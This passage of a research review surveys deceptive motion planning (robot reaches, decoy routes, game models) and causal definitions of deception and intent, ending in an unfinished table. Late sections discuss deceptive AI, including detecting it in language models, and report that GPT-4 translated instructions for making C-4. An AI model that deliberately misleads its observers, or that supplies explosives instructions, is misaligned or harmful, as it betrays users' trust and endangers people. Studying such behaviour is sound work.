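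A few viewers chose the correct bottle from the start, but for the wrong reasons. One thought the arm had moved far enough forward to swing round to the other bottle. A count of wrong answers would leave these viewers out, even though they held false beliefs about how the arm worked.

### Whether the robot meant it

Dragan and colleagues count a path as deceptive if it leads people to expect the wrong bottle, whether or not the robot planned that effect. They suggest that a robot with this planner could also measure how misleading its ordinary movements are, and so avoid deceiving people by accident.

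The researchers wanted to know whether people would see intent in the movement, so they invited 12 people to play a game against the arm. Players had to guess which bottle it would take and grab that bottle first, scoring more the faster they were. In two practice rounds, the arm went straight to one bottle and then straight to the other. In the third round, it made a deceptive reach.

Seven players thought the robot had deceived them intentionally, and five did not. Of those five, two thought a programmer had designed the movement by hand, so they attributed the intent to the programmer rather than the robot. The other three thought the arm had to move that way for mechanical reasons, such as needing to stretch.

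All 12 observers had faced the same planning method, so their disagreement makes observers' opinions a poor way to decide whether a movement was intentional. It is also hard to say who was right. The software chose the path because it made the correct bottle seem less likely to an observer, so the effect was not an accident. Whether that counts as intending to deceive depends on whether intent requires more than choosing an action for its effect on someone's beliefs.

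After the deceptive reach, players rated the robot as a better adversary and trusted it less. They also found it more engaging, but that result was not statistically significant after correcting for testing several ratings at once. One player who saw the deception as intentional trusted the robot no less, because it had not broken any rules. *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025), a study of a robot that plays tricks when handing something over, also gave each person only one deceptive encounter, so it's still unclear whether repeated tricks would damage trust further.

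### When the same trick stops working

In the last of their seven studies, Dragan and colleagues had 51 people watch a robot move six times. Each video paused at the midpoint so they could guess where the robot was going, then showed where it went. If there are only two goals and the robot always exaggerates towards the wrong one, people can learn to choose the other.

The researchers therefore treated the interaction as a game. In each round, the robot can lie by exaggerating its movement towards the decoy, or be truthful by moving legibly towards its actual goal. The observer can trust or distrust the movement. If the observer guesses correctly, it gains 1 point and the robot loses 1, and a wrong guess does the reverse. If the robot lies with probability p, an observer who always trusts it gets an average of (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p, points per round, and one who always distrusts it gets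 2p − 1. When p is 0.5, both averages are zero, so neither approach gives the observer an advantage.

One group saw only exaggerated movements, and another saw only ambiguous ones. A third group saw exaggerated movements in the first, second, fourth and sixth rounds and legible ones in the third and fifth.

In the first round, exaggeration deceived everyone who saw it, while the ambiguous path deceived only about 40%. By the sixth round, exaggeration had lost much of its effect, and the ambiguous path was significantly better at deceiving people. Over all six rounds, the mixture produced the most wrong guesses. Six rounds were too few to show its long-run success rate, because people in the mixed group still mostly trusted the robot. Dragan and colleagues expected that rate to fall to 50% over a longer series.

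The observer model cannot represent someone who expects tricks. As a simple extension, suppose the observer assigns some probability to the robot lying, and reads a lying robot's movement the opposite way. At (−1.5, 2) in the worked example, a trusting observer gives the true goal a probability of 0.08. An observer who thinks lies and honest movements equally likely gives it 0.5. One who expects a lie nine times out of ten gives it 0.83, so the movement leads this observer to the true goal.

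An honest reach can also mislead. Someone who has learned to distrust the robot might see it reach straight for the right-hand bottle and guess that it wants the left one. Under Dragan and colleagues' definition, that straight reach would be deceptive, even though it is the honest baseline for every other reach.

Ayub, Morales and Banerjee (2021), in *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception*, included direct movements for this reason. Sixty people each played 20 rounds against a simulated robot that could exaggerate, switch, stay ambiguous or go straight to its target. The three deceptive movements also had versions in which the robot doubled back at the last moment. For half the participants, the program chose strategies at random. For the other half, it became less likely to choose a strategy after using it, so that its choices would vary without following an obvious pattern.

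Participants moved a slider between the two targets throughout each round, which gave a continuous record of their guesses. Ayub and colleagues measured error as the slider's average distance from the true target, on a scale from 0 (always right) to 1 (always wrong). From the fifth round on, errors were significantly higher with the adaptive method than with random choice.

The average error with the adaptive method was 0.57 in the first round and then stayed close to 0.5. That looks more like leaving people unsure than misleading them, but an error of 0.5 is hard to interpret because different behavior can produce it. Someone who leaves the slider in the middle for the whole round gets 0.5, and so does someone who is sure of the wrong target for half the round and the right one for the other half. A second measure, confusion, adds up the slider's movements and gives more weight to later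 ones. It distinguishes these two people, but it gives the undecided one a score of zero, the same as someone who chose a target immediately and never wavered.

Ayub and colleagues report that direct movements did deceive people who had come to expect tricks, but their published averages combine all the strategies used in each round, so they do not show how often this happened. After 20 rounds against the adaptive program, all the participants they asked said the robot's movements were intentional, compared with seven of the 12 people who had seen the arm deceive them once.

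### Observers who learn or plan for deception

More recent work replaces the fixed observer with one that adapts. Cao and colleagues first trained a neural network to recognise goals from honest routes on maps with five possible destinations. They then ran it against a deceptive traveller 400 times, showing it between 40% and 60% of each route before it guessed the goal.

A planner that kept its routes ambiguous did well at first, because the network had not been trained on deceptive routes, but it lost its advantage as the network learned. Another planner changed its routes after every round in response to the network's last guess. It also fell behind, because the network had already learned from that round before the next one began. Cao and colleagues designed their planner to anticipate how the network would learn. It kept the probability that the network assigned to the true goal lowest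 throughout, although its routes were slightly longer.

They also tested the planners against simulated pirates that chased the traveller towards whichever destination the network rated most likely. The pirates caught every kind of traveller more often as the network gained experience, but this increase was slowest for the new planner. So even the most successful deception in this study became less useful with repetition.

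Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Path Planning*, give the observer a different advantage by letting it know from the start that the actor may be deceptive. An Attacker travels through a network of places to one of two goals. At each step, a Defender must permanently commit some resources to one of the goals. The Attacker wants as few resources as possible at its true goal when it arrives.

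This Defender considers both how efficient a step would be for each goal and how often an Attacker with that goal would take it, given that Attackers sometimes choose misleading routes. In Rostobaya and colleagues' solution, the Defender responds to new progress towards the goal it initially considered more likely. If half the length of a step brings the Attacker closer to that goal than it has been before, the Defender commits resources there with a probability of one half.

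An Attacker that really wants the likelier goal then has the same expected total whichever route it takes, as long as it avoids the other goal on the way. For example, if the goal is 3.5 units away, an average of 3.5 units of resources will be there after either a direct route or a detour. The Attacker loses nothing by sometimes taking the route that an Attacker with the other goal would take, which makes the two hard to tell apart. A detour may therefore not benefit the Attacker that takes it but still be part of a strategy that is beneficial overall.

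Dragan and colleagues don't include benefit in their definition or objectives. Their robot scores a path by what the observer believes, so a reach can be deceptive even if nobody acts on that belief and the robot gains nothing. Rostobaya and colleagues instead require an advantage, measured by where the Defender's resources end up. A path that produces a strong false belief after the Defender has committed its last resources would score well with the bottle-reaching planner but have no value in their game.

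### Observers who see only part of the movement

In all these studies, the observer watches the movement from its start, at least until a chosen stopping point. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) instead simulates friendly and hostile observers who each see only one region. It applies the same formula to the part of the path that each observer can see. Its legibility score is the average probability of the true goal, with more weight on earlier moments.

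In one test, a friendly and a hostile observer watched overlapping regions near the goals. A straight path scored 0.438 for both. A second path, planned to inform the friendly observer and point the hostile one to a decoy, scored 0.539 for the friendly observer and 0.294 for the hostile one. If we call a path misleading when it scores below 0.4, the second path would be honest for the friendly observer and misleading for the hostile one.

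A second score, which measures how strongly the path suggested the decoy, gives a different result. For the hostile observer, it was higher on the straight path (0.057) than on the decoy path (0.021). Yammanuru and colleagues attribute this to the robot spending longer in that observer's view on the straight path.

The robot could also go round the hostile observer's region, which gave a legibility score of 0 for that observer. The researchers treat this as complete success at hiding the goal, but the score is 0 only because their rule assigns the true goal a probability of 0 when the observer sees nothing. A real observer would still have a prior, and with two equally likely bottles, an unseen reach would leave the probability at 0.5. If we accept the score of 0, a robot that nobody saw would count as more deceptive than any of the reaches that fooled people.

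## Routes past a decoy and how much of a path is deceptive

Someone crossing a map can mislead an observer for part of the journey and inform them for the rest. *Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) proposed several measures of how much of a route deceives. In its example, a convoy takes a VIP to one of five possible destinations while an observer tries to work out where to send an assassin.

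They treat the map as a network of places and links, where each link has a cost, usually its length. The observer starts out thinking all the goals are equally likely and reranks them at every place the actor reaches. The most probable goal is the one with the lowest *cost difference*, which is the lowest cost of reaching it from the actor's current position minus the lowest cost of reaching it from the start. As in the bottle reach, only the actor's current position matters, so a planner can work out the ranking for every place on the map before anyone moves.

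### A walk across a tiled floor

Masters and Sardina use "step" to mean a place on the route, not a move. A *truthful step* is one where the real goal is more probable than any other goal. Every other step is a *deceptive step*, including one where the real goal ties with another.

Suppose square tiles cover the floor of the hall, and the woman moves one tile at a time, forwards or sideways. She starts at column 3 of row 0. Both doors are in row 4, with her decoy, the left door, at column 0 and her real goal, the right door, at column 6, so each is seven moves away. She steps left to column 2, walks forward to row 3, steps right to column 3, walks forward to row 4 and follows the wall to the right door. The route takes nine moves and covers ten tiles, including the one she starts on.

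At column 2 of row 3, she is three moves from the left door and five from the right one. The cost differences are −4 for the left door and −2 for the right, so the left door is more probable. Moving forward within a column shortens her distance to both doors equally, so the probabilities stay the same. The table's probabilities come from applying the exponential rule from the bottle reach to the cost differences.

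| Column | Tiles on her route | Probability of the right door | Label | Lead of the left door | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.12 | Deceptive | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.50 | Deceptive (tie) | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.88 | Truthful | −0.76 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.98 | Truthful | −0.96 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.998 | Truthful | −1.00 | 0.02 |

Her route has seven deceptive steps, or four if we leave out the ties.

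The last two columns show how strongly each tile deceives, which Masters and Sardina call *magnitude*. They measure deceit by how much more probable the most likely wrong goal is than the real one. They measure disguise by entropy, which runs from 0 bits, when the guard is certain, to 1 bit, when both doors are equally likely. Entropy alone can't distinguish an observer who is wrong from one who is right. It is the same in columns 2 and 4, although the guard is fairly sure of the wrong door in one and of the right door in the other.

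### Density and extent

Masters and Sardina define the *density* of a route's deception as one divided by the number of truthful steps. The woman's route has three truthful steps, so its density is 1/3.

The *last deceptive point* is the deceptive step after which every step is truthful. On her route, it is the tile in column 3 against the far wall. They measure the *extent* of the deception as how much closer this point is to the goal than the start is, by the shortest routes. The start is seven moves from the right door and the last deceptive point is three moves from it, so the extent is four moves. If she first paced in front of the left door for an hour, she would deceive the guard for longer, but the extent would still be four.

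Suppose she had begun by stepping right, then forward, before turning left. That would add two truthful steps and lower the density to 1/5, but the last deceptive point would not move. Masters and Sardina would call her original route strongly deceptive and this one weakly deceptive, because it includes truthful steps before the last deceptive point.

One of the shortest routes to the right door takes seven moves, going straight up the middle and then along the wall. It has five deceptive steps, all ties. Its density and extent are the same as those of her original route, which bends left, so only magnitude distinguishes the two. Another of the shortest routes goes right first and then forward, and its only deceptive step is the start. Using "the shortest path" as the honest baseline therefore requires specifying which shortest path is meant.

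The layout of the goals limits how late the last deceptive point can come. Let a be the distance from the start to the real goal, b the distance from the start to the decoy, and c the distance between the two goals. On a shortest route between the goals, the two cost differences are equal at this distance from the real goal:

radius = (c + a − b) / 2

Inside this radius, the real goal is always the most probable goal. In the hall, the radius is (6 + 7 − 7)/2, or three tiles, so the woman's route has the greatest possible extent. With several decoys, the smallest of their radii applies.

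Masters and Sardina tested four deceptive strategies on 50 problems using video-game maps with four possible goals. They checked each route at six points between the start and the radius. Two strategies produced routes that were deceptive at every check. One went to a decoy first, with an average route length of 375, compared with 216 for the shortest route. The other searched for the shortest route that avoided truthful steps until the radius, and its length was only 249. Masters and Sardina expected people to realise that the decoy was not the goal as soon as the actor reached it without stopping, although the route would still count as deceptive under the observer model until the radius.

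The shortest routes were not planned to deceive, yet they were deceptive 78% of the time at the first check and 12% of the time at the last. To judge how much deception a planner added, we therefore need to compare its count of deceptive steps with the count for a direct route.

### When the floor has no tiles

On a real floor, the number of steps depends on how often we record the woman's position. Suppose her position is deceptive for the first five seconds of a walk and truthful for the last two. A camera that takes 10 pictures a second records 50 deceptive steps and 20 truthful ones, so the density is 1/20. At 20 pictures a second, it records 100 deceptive steps and 40 truthful ones, so the density is 1/40. Doubling the camera's rate therefore makes the same walk twice as deceptive when measured by the number of deceptive steps, but half as deceptive when measured by density.

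We can avoid this by using the share of *time* during which her position is deceptive, which is five-sevenths at either rate. We could also use the share of *distance*. The two shares agree if she moves at a constant speed, but not if she changes speed. Suppose the first 6 metres of a 10-metre route are deceptive, and she walks them at 1 metre per second, then runs the last 4 metres at 4 metres per second. The deceptive part makes up 60% of the distance but 86% of the time. If she runs the deceptive part and walks the rest, its share of the time falls to 27%.

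The guard has one second to reach the right door in the first case and four in the second, so time seems the better measure when the observer has to react. Distance is more useful for comparing planned routes with no set speed. A pause in front of the left door adds to the deceptive time but not to the deceptive distance, so distance poorly measures the hovering that worked well in the experiments with a simulated robot.

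Extent depends much less on the sampling rate, because it is a distance to the goal, but the last deceptive point can be sensitive to small measurement errors. A walk up the middle produces exact ties on the tiles, but on a real floor a position 1 cm to the right of the middle is truthful and one 1 cm to the left is deceptive, so a small camera error could decide the label. More pictures can only move the last deceptive point later, because each one is another chance to record her on the left, correctly or by mistake. A researcher could require the real goal to lead by some margin, but would then have to choose that margin.

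We could also judge a route only by its result, not by how much of it deceives. Ornik and Topcu (2018), in *Deception in Optimal Control*, define rewards that depend on the observer's beliefs, and note that their definitions also work in continuous time. In their example, robbers gain if the police expect them at a different bank when they arrive, and lose if the police expect them at the right one. The robbers can gain only if the police are slow to change their minds. They could never win against Masters and Sardina's observer, because it always ranks the real goal first by the time they arrive.

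### Testing planned routes on people

*Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Savas, Verginis and Topcu, 2021) presents a planner for environments where an action's outcome is uncertain. To exaggerate, the planner gives each place a penalty equal to one minus the likeliest decoy's lead over the true goal in the observer's estimate, and finds the plan with the lowest expected total penalty for the whole journey. If the observer expects almost random movement, no route can mislead them, and the planner takes the shortest one.

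In their first user study, 320 people recruited online each saw the first 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of one route across a 9 × 9 grid with obstacles and two possible goals. They guessed the goal and rated their confidence. The route came from the new planner, the gradient method used for the bottle reach, a method that visits a decoy first, or a baseline that takes the shortest path. Twenty people saw each combination of method and percentage.

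The new planner's routes produced wrong guesses about ten times as often as the baseline and twice as often as the gradient method. Because the gradient method takes small steps, it can miss a better route on the other side of an obstacle. Visiting a decoy first also misled significantly more people than the gradient method or the baseline did, so this simple rule can work well when the decoy is far from the real goal.

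A ratio of ten is sensitive to small changes in the baseline. Eighty people saw each method's route. If, for example, 40 had guessed wrong with the new planner and 4 with the baseline, two more baseline errors would have reduced the ratio to about seven. The main published statistical test also uses the degrees of freedom for three methods and 240 people, which doesn't match the study's design.

The stopping points raise the same question as the share of distance. The halfway point of a long detour may be near the decoy, while the halfway point of a direct path is much closer to the real goal. Stopping both at 50% compares the routes at equal shares of their length, not at equal times or equal distances from the goal.

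A second study, with 240 people and four possible goals, compared the three deceptive methods. The decoy-first route did badly because the nearest decoy lay on the shortest path, so the route was the same as the baseline. Savas and colleagues found no significant difference between their planner and the gradient method in how often people's first guess was wrong. But they also asked people for the second most likely goal, and both guesses were wrong significantly more often with their planner. Someone whose first guess is wrong but whose second is right counts as deceived under the first measure but not the second.

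### Continuous actions, moving decoys and teams

*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains* (Lewis and Miller, 2023) extended deceptive planning to actors that can choose any direction and a speed from a continuous range. An earlier learning method considered every possible action, which is impossible when there are infinitely many. In the new method, a separate learner for each possible goal proposes one action. The method discards proposals that make too little progress towards the real goal and favours the remaining proposal that would leave the observer most uncertain.

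Time in their simulation still passes in steps, and one of their measures is the number of steps after the last deceptive point. An actor who slowed to half speed after this point would take twice as many steps to finish the same path, so she would look less deceptive. Another measure is the real goal's probability at set percentages of the path. By this measure, the earlier method looked the most deceptive near the end in the continuous setting. But some of its paths never reached the goal, so they had no truthful ending to make them look less deceptive.

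In a grid chase like the one with simulated pirates described earlier, the actor was caught in 54.0% of runs with the new method, compared with 64.5% when it acted honestly and 79.5% with the older method when that had to learn by trial and error. Even the new method sometimes deceived to no purpose. Some detours made the pirate less sure of the real goal without changing where it went, and others sent the pirate towards a decoy that lay on its way to the real goal. Lewis and Miller conclude that the actor would need to consider the pirate's position to avoid such mistakes.

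The planner that Fang and colleagues published in May 2026 plans only a few steps ahead. It scores each short candidate path, chooses one at random with better-scoring paths more likely, and plans again after moving, so it can handle a decoy that moves during the journey. In one simulation, a decoy slid down one side of the map while the actor tried to stay equally far from it and from the real goal. When the decoy moves, the same place can be deceptive at one moment and truthful a few seconds later, so we can't label every place on the map in advance.

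Fang and colleagues also offer a score that does not need an observer model. At each time step, it compares the actor's direction of travel with the directions of the real goal and the decoy, and then averages the difference between the two angles. Sampling twice as often should hardly change this average. But an actor who heads for the decoy for half the time and the real goal for the other half could score close to zero, the same as one who heads midway between them. Fang and colleagues describe negative scores as pointing towards the decoy, but their printed formula gives movement towards the decoy a positive score.

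Their planner can coordinate several actors. In a volleyball simulation, three runners threaten one side of the court while a fourth keeps open a route for the real attack on the other. Each of the three may go exactly where she appears to be going and still help mislead the defenders about where the attack will come. We could count this as three deceptive runs, one team deception, or no deceptive runs if we judge each runner only by her own destination. In another simulation, two actors share a limit on extra distance, and the one whose detours add less distance does more of the deceiving. Fang and colleagues did not test any of these paths on observers, so the simulations don't show how many people the planner would fool.

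### Any wrong goal or a chosen one

With more than two goals, an observer can be wrong in several ways. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues, 2025) calls deception *diversionary* if it leads the observer to any wrong conclusion and *targeted* if it leads to one the deceiver has chosen. In *equivocal* deception, the observer finds the truth and a chosen falsehood equally likely, much as on an ambiguous path.

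The test of these ideas used a simulated computer network, not movement. An adversary watched one real agent and four decoys and tried to identify the real one. In 100 runs at one setting of the diversionary method, the adversary never chose the real agent, and it chose the four decoys 17, 13, 8 and 62 times.

All 100 runs are therefore diversionary deceptions. If the deceiver had wanted the adversary to choose the fourth decoy, 62 runs would have succeeded, compared with only 8 for the third decoy. But the method didn't aim for a particular decoy, so the 62 runs don't count as targeted deception even though they look like it. To tell which kind of deception occurred, we need to know the deceiver's intent as well as the result.

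Increasing the deception setting did not always help. When the setting was nearly doubled, the adversary found the real agent in 42 of 100 runs. With Kim and colleagues' targeted method, however, the adversary chose the intended decoy in all 100 runs at every non-zero setting they tried with a single target.

Masters and Sardina's definition of a deceptive step is diversionary, because a step qualifies if any decoy matches or overtakes the real goal in probability. The definition can miss cases where the observer is probably wrong. If the guard gives the real door a probability of 0.4 and two other doors 0.35 and 0.25, the step counts as truthful, even though he thinks there is a 60% chance she will use one of the other two.

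### Marking suspicion as it happens

In *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour* (2026), Masters, Gallagher and colleagues let people respond while the movement continued, whereas viewers of a stopped video give one answer about one moment. They showed 30 people videos of robots in a warehouse and a hospital, and of trucks and planes delivering chemicals. Some possible goals were safe and others were dangerous, such as a robot touching a hospital scanner. Viewers could press "Safe" to end the video, or "Suspicious", which then allowed them to press "Stop".

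The deceptive videos used "shoe-tying" detours, named after the film detective who bends to tie a shoelace while following a suspect. The program travels halfway to its real goal by the best route, then picks a random place that is not one of the known goals and goes there as though it had a reason to. It repeats this until it is close to the real goal. The first half of each cycle heads directly for the real goal, so some of its steps may be truthful by the 2017 definition. The detours are also hard to score with the earlier observer model, which includes only the known goals and so can't represent the possibility that the program is going somewhere else for another reason.

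The other videos showed a direct route to a safe goal, a direct route to a dangerous one, an ambiguous route, or loitering near a dangerous goal. The table gives some of the results from 430 viewings.

| Behaviour | Pressed "Suspicious" | Pressed "Safe" | Average steps before "Suspicious" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct to a safe goal | 23% | 52.9% | 13.6 |
| Direct to a dangerous goal | 91.7% | 6% | 16.2 |
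| Shoe-tying detours | 88.4% | 11.6% | 30.2 |
| Ambiguous route | 84.7% | 9.4% | 23.9 |
| Loitering | 87.4% | 9.2% | 22.3 |

Shoe-tying made people suspicious about as often as a direct approach to danger did, but later. If we count a viewer as deceived only when they call a dangerous actor safe, shoe-tying succeeded in 11.6% of viewings and a direct approach, which involved no deception, in 6%. Almost all of the benefit of shoe-tying came from delaying suspicion, which a count of final judgements doesn't measure.

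It is less clear how much of the delay came from deception and how much from the longer route. Masters and colleagues say that the differences in timing remained when they scaled the step counts by the length of each plan. Elsewhere, they report that the type of behaviour had no significant effect after adjusting for length (p = 0.687), but the accompanying test statistic implies a p-value far below 0.001. As a separate check, they measured how close actors were to the nearest dangerous goal when viewers pressed "Suspicious". The average was 11.6 steps for shoe-tying actors and 14.7 for direct ones. Actors on shoe-tying and ambiguous routes, taken together, got significantly closer than those showing the other behaviours.

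Suspicion is also different from a false belief. A viewer who presses "Suspicious" may have no idea which goal the robot wants, and one who hasn't pressed anything may still be undecided. The instructions told viewers that the actors knew they might be watched and that some of them might mean harm, so viewers were probably more alert than a passer-by would be. They could press each button only once and couldn't undo a press, so the record shows when suspicion began but not whether it later faded.

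Loitering kept viewers suspicious the longest. On average, they watched about eight actions between pressing "Suspicious" and "Stop", compared with about four for shoe-tying and two or three for the direct approach to danger. The loitering actors went straight to the edge of the region where the dangerous goal became the most probable, then moved at random.

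## The two-bottle reach as a causal model

A robot arm that swings left on its way to the right-hand bottle gets the same deception score whether it is misleading someone or avoiding a jar. To tell these cases apart, we have to ask what the arm would have done if the jar were gone or nobody were watching.

Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, provide a tool for such questions called a *structural causal game*. It is a diagram with circles for chance events, squares for decisions and diamonds for payoffs. A solid arrow means that one variable affects another, and a dotted arrow means that an agent sees a variable before deciding. Each agent follows a policy, a rule that turns what the agent sees into a choice. All the randomness comes from background variables, so fixing those and the policies determines everything else. We can then set one variable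 by hand, ignoring whatever normally determines it, and work out what else would change.

### The reach as a game

In this invented game, a human observer sits opposite the robot and tries to grab the bottle it is reaching for. The robot's joints let it swing out to the left but not to the right, so it always reaches directly for the left bottle. For the right bottle, it can reach directly or take a curved path that starts exactly like a reach for the left bottle and turns halfway. The observer has to move at the halfway point.

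| Variable | What determines it |
|---|---|
| True goal | Chance: the left bottle on 60% of reaches, the right on 40% |
| Trajectory | The robot's decision, made knowing the true goal |
| Observer's guess | The first half of the trajectory |
| Observer's move | The observer's decision, based on the guess |
| Observer's payoff | 10 points for grabbing the bottle the robot wants |
| Robot's payoff | 10 points if the observer grabs the other bottle, minus 2 for a curved path |

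When the right bottle is the goal, a curved reach earns the robot 8 points because the observer goes left. A direct reach earns it nothing, because only a reach for the right bottle can start that way, so the observer goes right. The robot therefore always curves its reach for the right bottle. Even if the observer knows this, every reach begins the same way, and the left bottle is still the more likely goal, at 60%. Neither can gain by changing only its own policy, so the two policies form a Nash equilibrium.

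*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) uses a war game with much the same structure. The first player is strong nine times in ten and chooses whether to defend or retreat. The second wants to attack only if the first is weak, and sees the first player's choice but not its strength. A weak first player would rather retreat, but defends to avoid an attack, which would be worse for it than defending.

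### Reading belief and intention from behaviour

Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an actor deceives an observer about a proposition if the actor intends to bring about the observer's decision, the observer believes the proposition although it is false, and the actor does not believe it. They define belief and intention by what an agent does and would do, so that the definition can be applied to machines without speculating about their minds.

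An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition was true, and would have acted differently had it known the proposition was false. When the robot reaches for the right bottle, the proposition "the robot wants the left bottle" is false. The observer believes it, because he goes left, as he would if he knew it was true, and would have gone right had he known it was false. The robot finishes at the right bottle, which it would not do if it took the left one to be its goal, so it does not believe the proposition.

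*The Reasons that Agents Act*, a later paper by Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), gives the clearest definition of intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good were it guaranteed to produce that outcome too. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car, which is inside. If he were sure to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If the car were sure to burn anyway, he would still light the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car, even though he knew the fire would destroy it.

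The robot's curve earns 8 points. If the observer were certain to go left anyway, a direct reach would earn 10. The robot therefore intends him to go left, and the reach meets all three conditions.

The condition about the actor's own belief excludes honest errors. Ward and colleagues give the example of a tennis umpire who sincerely but wrongly calls a ball in. A robot whose camera had mixed up the bottles might likewise head left by mistake and correct itself halfway. The observer would be just as wrong, but the robot would not have deceived him.

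These conditions also appear in the longer follow-up paper, *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, according to the summary in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026). If an agent would respond the same way whether a proposition were true or false, its behaviour cannot reveal whether it believes the proposition. For example, a guard who wrongly expects someone to go to the left door, but would stay at his post wherever she went, has no identifiable belief about where she is going.

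### Three tests for the same curve

The definition suggests three experiments. The first is to replace the curved path with a direct one, keep the observer's policy fixed, and see whether his guess changes. In the game, it changes from left to right. The curve therefore caused the wrong guess, but this direct-path test doesn't show why the robot curved.

To find that out, we have to let the robot change its policy. Hammond and colleagues distinguish interventions made after agents have settled on their policies from those the agents know about beforehand. In their example, a firm hires people partly because they have a degree, since hard workers find university less of a burden. If someone secretly forces a worker to attend, the firm's hiring rule stays the same. If the firm knows that a lottery now decides who attends, it can no longer infer anything about a worker from a degree, so it changes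 its rule. The direct-path test is a secret intervention, while the other two tests only work if the robot knows about the change.

In the blindfold test, the observer can't see the reach and the robot replans. The observer goes left, since that is the likelier goal. The robot can now get its 10 points without the detour, so its reach no longer curves. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses a similar method in the war game, but to prevent deception rather than diagnose it. A simulated player trained normally learned to defend even when weak, while one trained without the link from its action to the opponent's decision learned to retreat when weak.

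The guaranteed-guess test fixes the observer's wrong guess in advance, for instance by having him promise to go left regardless of what the robot does. If the robot then reaches directly instead of curving, it had been curving to produce that guess. Ward and colleagues apply the same reasoning to CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level to collect a coin. Other researchers had trained one agent with the coin always at the far end. When they put the coin right in front of it, the agent still ran to the end, so getting the coin had not been a sufficient reason for running there. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change course.

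In this game the blindfold and the guarantee have the same effect, because each leaves the robot unable to influence the observer. Their effects can differ when the robot has some other reason to care about being watched. The table compares the original robot with two others that make the same curve but gain nothing from the observer's mistake. One has to go around a glass jar that the observer can't see. The other has a safety rule to keep its hand visible to anyone watching, and a lamp would hide the hand if it reached directly.

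| Test | Curves to mislead | Curves round a jar | Curves to stay visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a direct path instead | Guess changes | Guess changes | Guess changes |
| Blindfold the observer | Curve disappears | Curve remains | Curve disappears |
| Guarantee the wrong guess | Curve disappears | Curve remains | Curve remains |

A researcher who used only the direct-path test would count all three curves as deceptive. Adding the blindfold test would exclude the curve due to the jar, but only the guarantee would exclude the curve due to the safety rule.

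Neither of the last two tests shows that an influence is misleading. A robot that swings wide to show its partner which bottle it wants would also stop swinging wide if the partner were blindfolded or already certain to guess correctly. So we still have to check whether the partner's guess was false.

### When there are two reasons for the curve

Suppose the original robot, which does gain from the observer's mistake, also has a jar in its way and would lose 100 points by hitting it. The robot still curves when the observer is blindfolded and when his wrong guess is guaranteed. Both tests suggest that the curve has nothing to do with him.

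Ward and colleagues' fuller definition gives a different answer because it allows for several reasons at once. If we guaranteed only that a direct reach would miss the jar, the observer would follow it to the right and the robot would earn 0, which is worse than the 8 it gets by curving. If we guaranteed only the wrong guess, a direct reach would still hit the jar. A direct reach becomes as good as the curve only when we guarantee both, so the robot intends both to avoid the jar and to mislead the observer.

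This seems right when a wrong guess is worth 10 points, since the robot would have given up 2 points for the detour even without a jar. If a wrong guess were worth only 1 point, the robot would score −1 for the curve and 0 for a direct reach that missed the jar. Avoiding the jar would then explain the curve by itself, and the wrong guess would be a side-effect. The cut-off is where the value of misleading the observer equals the points lost to the detour. Experimenters should take the jar away and watch the robot reach again to find out which side of the cut-off it is on.

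### Actors that cannot adapt

The tests also assume that the actor adapts sensibly when its situation changes. Ward and colleagues prove that intention inferred from behaviour matches the agent's own reasons if the agent always chooses the best policy for the new circumstances and departs from its default only when it gains by doing so. A robot that replays a stored curve would fail the blindfold and guaranteed-guess tests even if its programmer designed the curve to mislead.

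Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, make a related distinction between conditioned and tactical deception. A dog may whine at the door as though it needs the toilet, then go out and play. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors. A poker player bluffs because of what she thinks her opponent will believe, and would stop if she thought the bluff would fail. Smith and colleagues argue that we can't label an example as tactical without knowing what the actor would have done in other scenarios. Sampras's serve, which opponents could hardly read, would probably look conditioned by this standard, because he would have tossed the ball the same way to a blindfolded receiver.

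Another option for programmed robots is to assess intent at the level of design, as Starace and colleagues would, by asking whether someone built the algorithm that way in order to produce the outcome. The planner that Dragan and colleagues wrote for their two-bottle reach maximises the probability that an observer gives to the decoy, so its deception is clearly intentional by this standard. It would also pass the blindfold test, but only because its search starts from the most efficient path. With nobody watching, every path would score equally on its objective, so the arm would keep to that starting path and go straight.

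An intervention can also change more than the experimenter intended. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, a language model from 2023, to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, the guaranteed-outcome test implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the extra sentence drew attention to what the text was about. Similarly, blindfolding a person next to a robot arm could trigger a safety routine that changes the arm's path for reasons unrelated to deception.

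### Grading deception by what it costs

Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, take a different approach, which does not depend on the actor's reasons. They grade deception by *regret*, meaning how much worse the observer does than if he had ignored the actor and relied on his prior beliefs:

regret = expected reward when acting on prior beliefs − expected reward after observing the actor

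An actor with positive regret is deceptive, one with negative regret is altruistic, and one with zero regret is neutral. (The printed equation reverses the two terms, but the intended sign is clear from the explanation.) The reward can be the observer's success at a task, the accuracy of his beliefs, or a mixture of the two.

They compared these scores with the judgements of fifty people, who each read ten exchanges from each of three situations and rated how deceptive the speaker was from 1 to 5. The table gives the correlations between those ratings and each measure, along with GPT-4's own ratings.

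| Situation | Task regret | Belief regret | Both combined | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling a house | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
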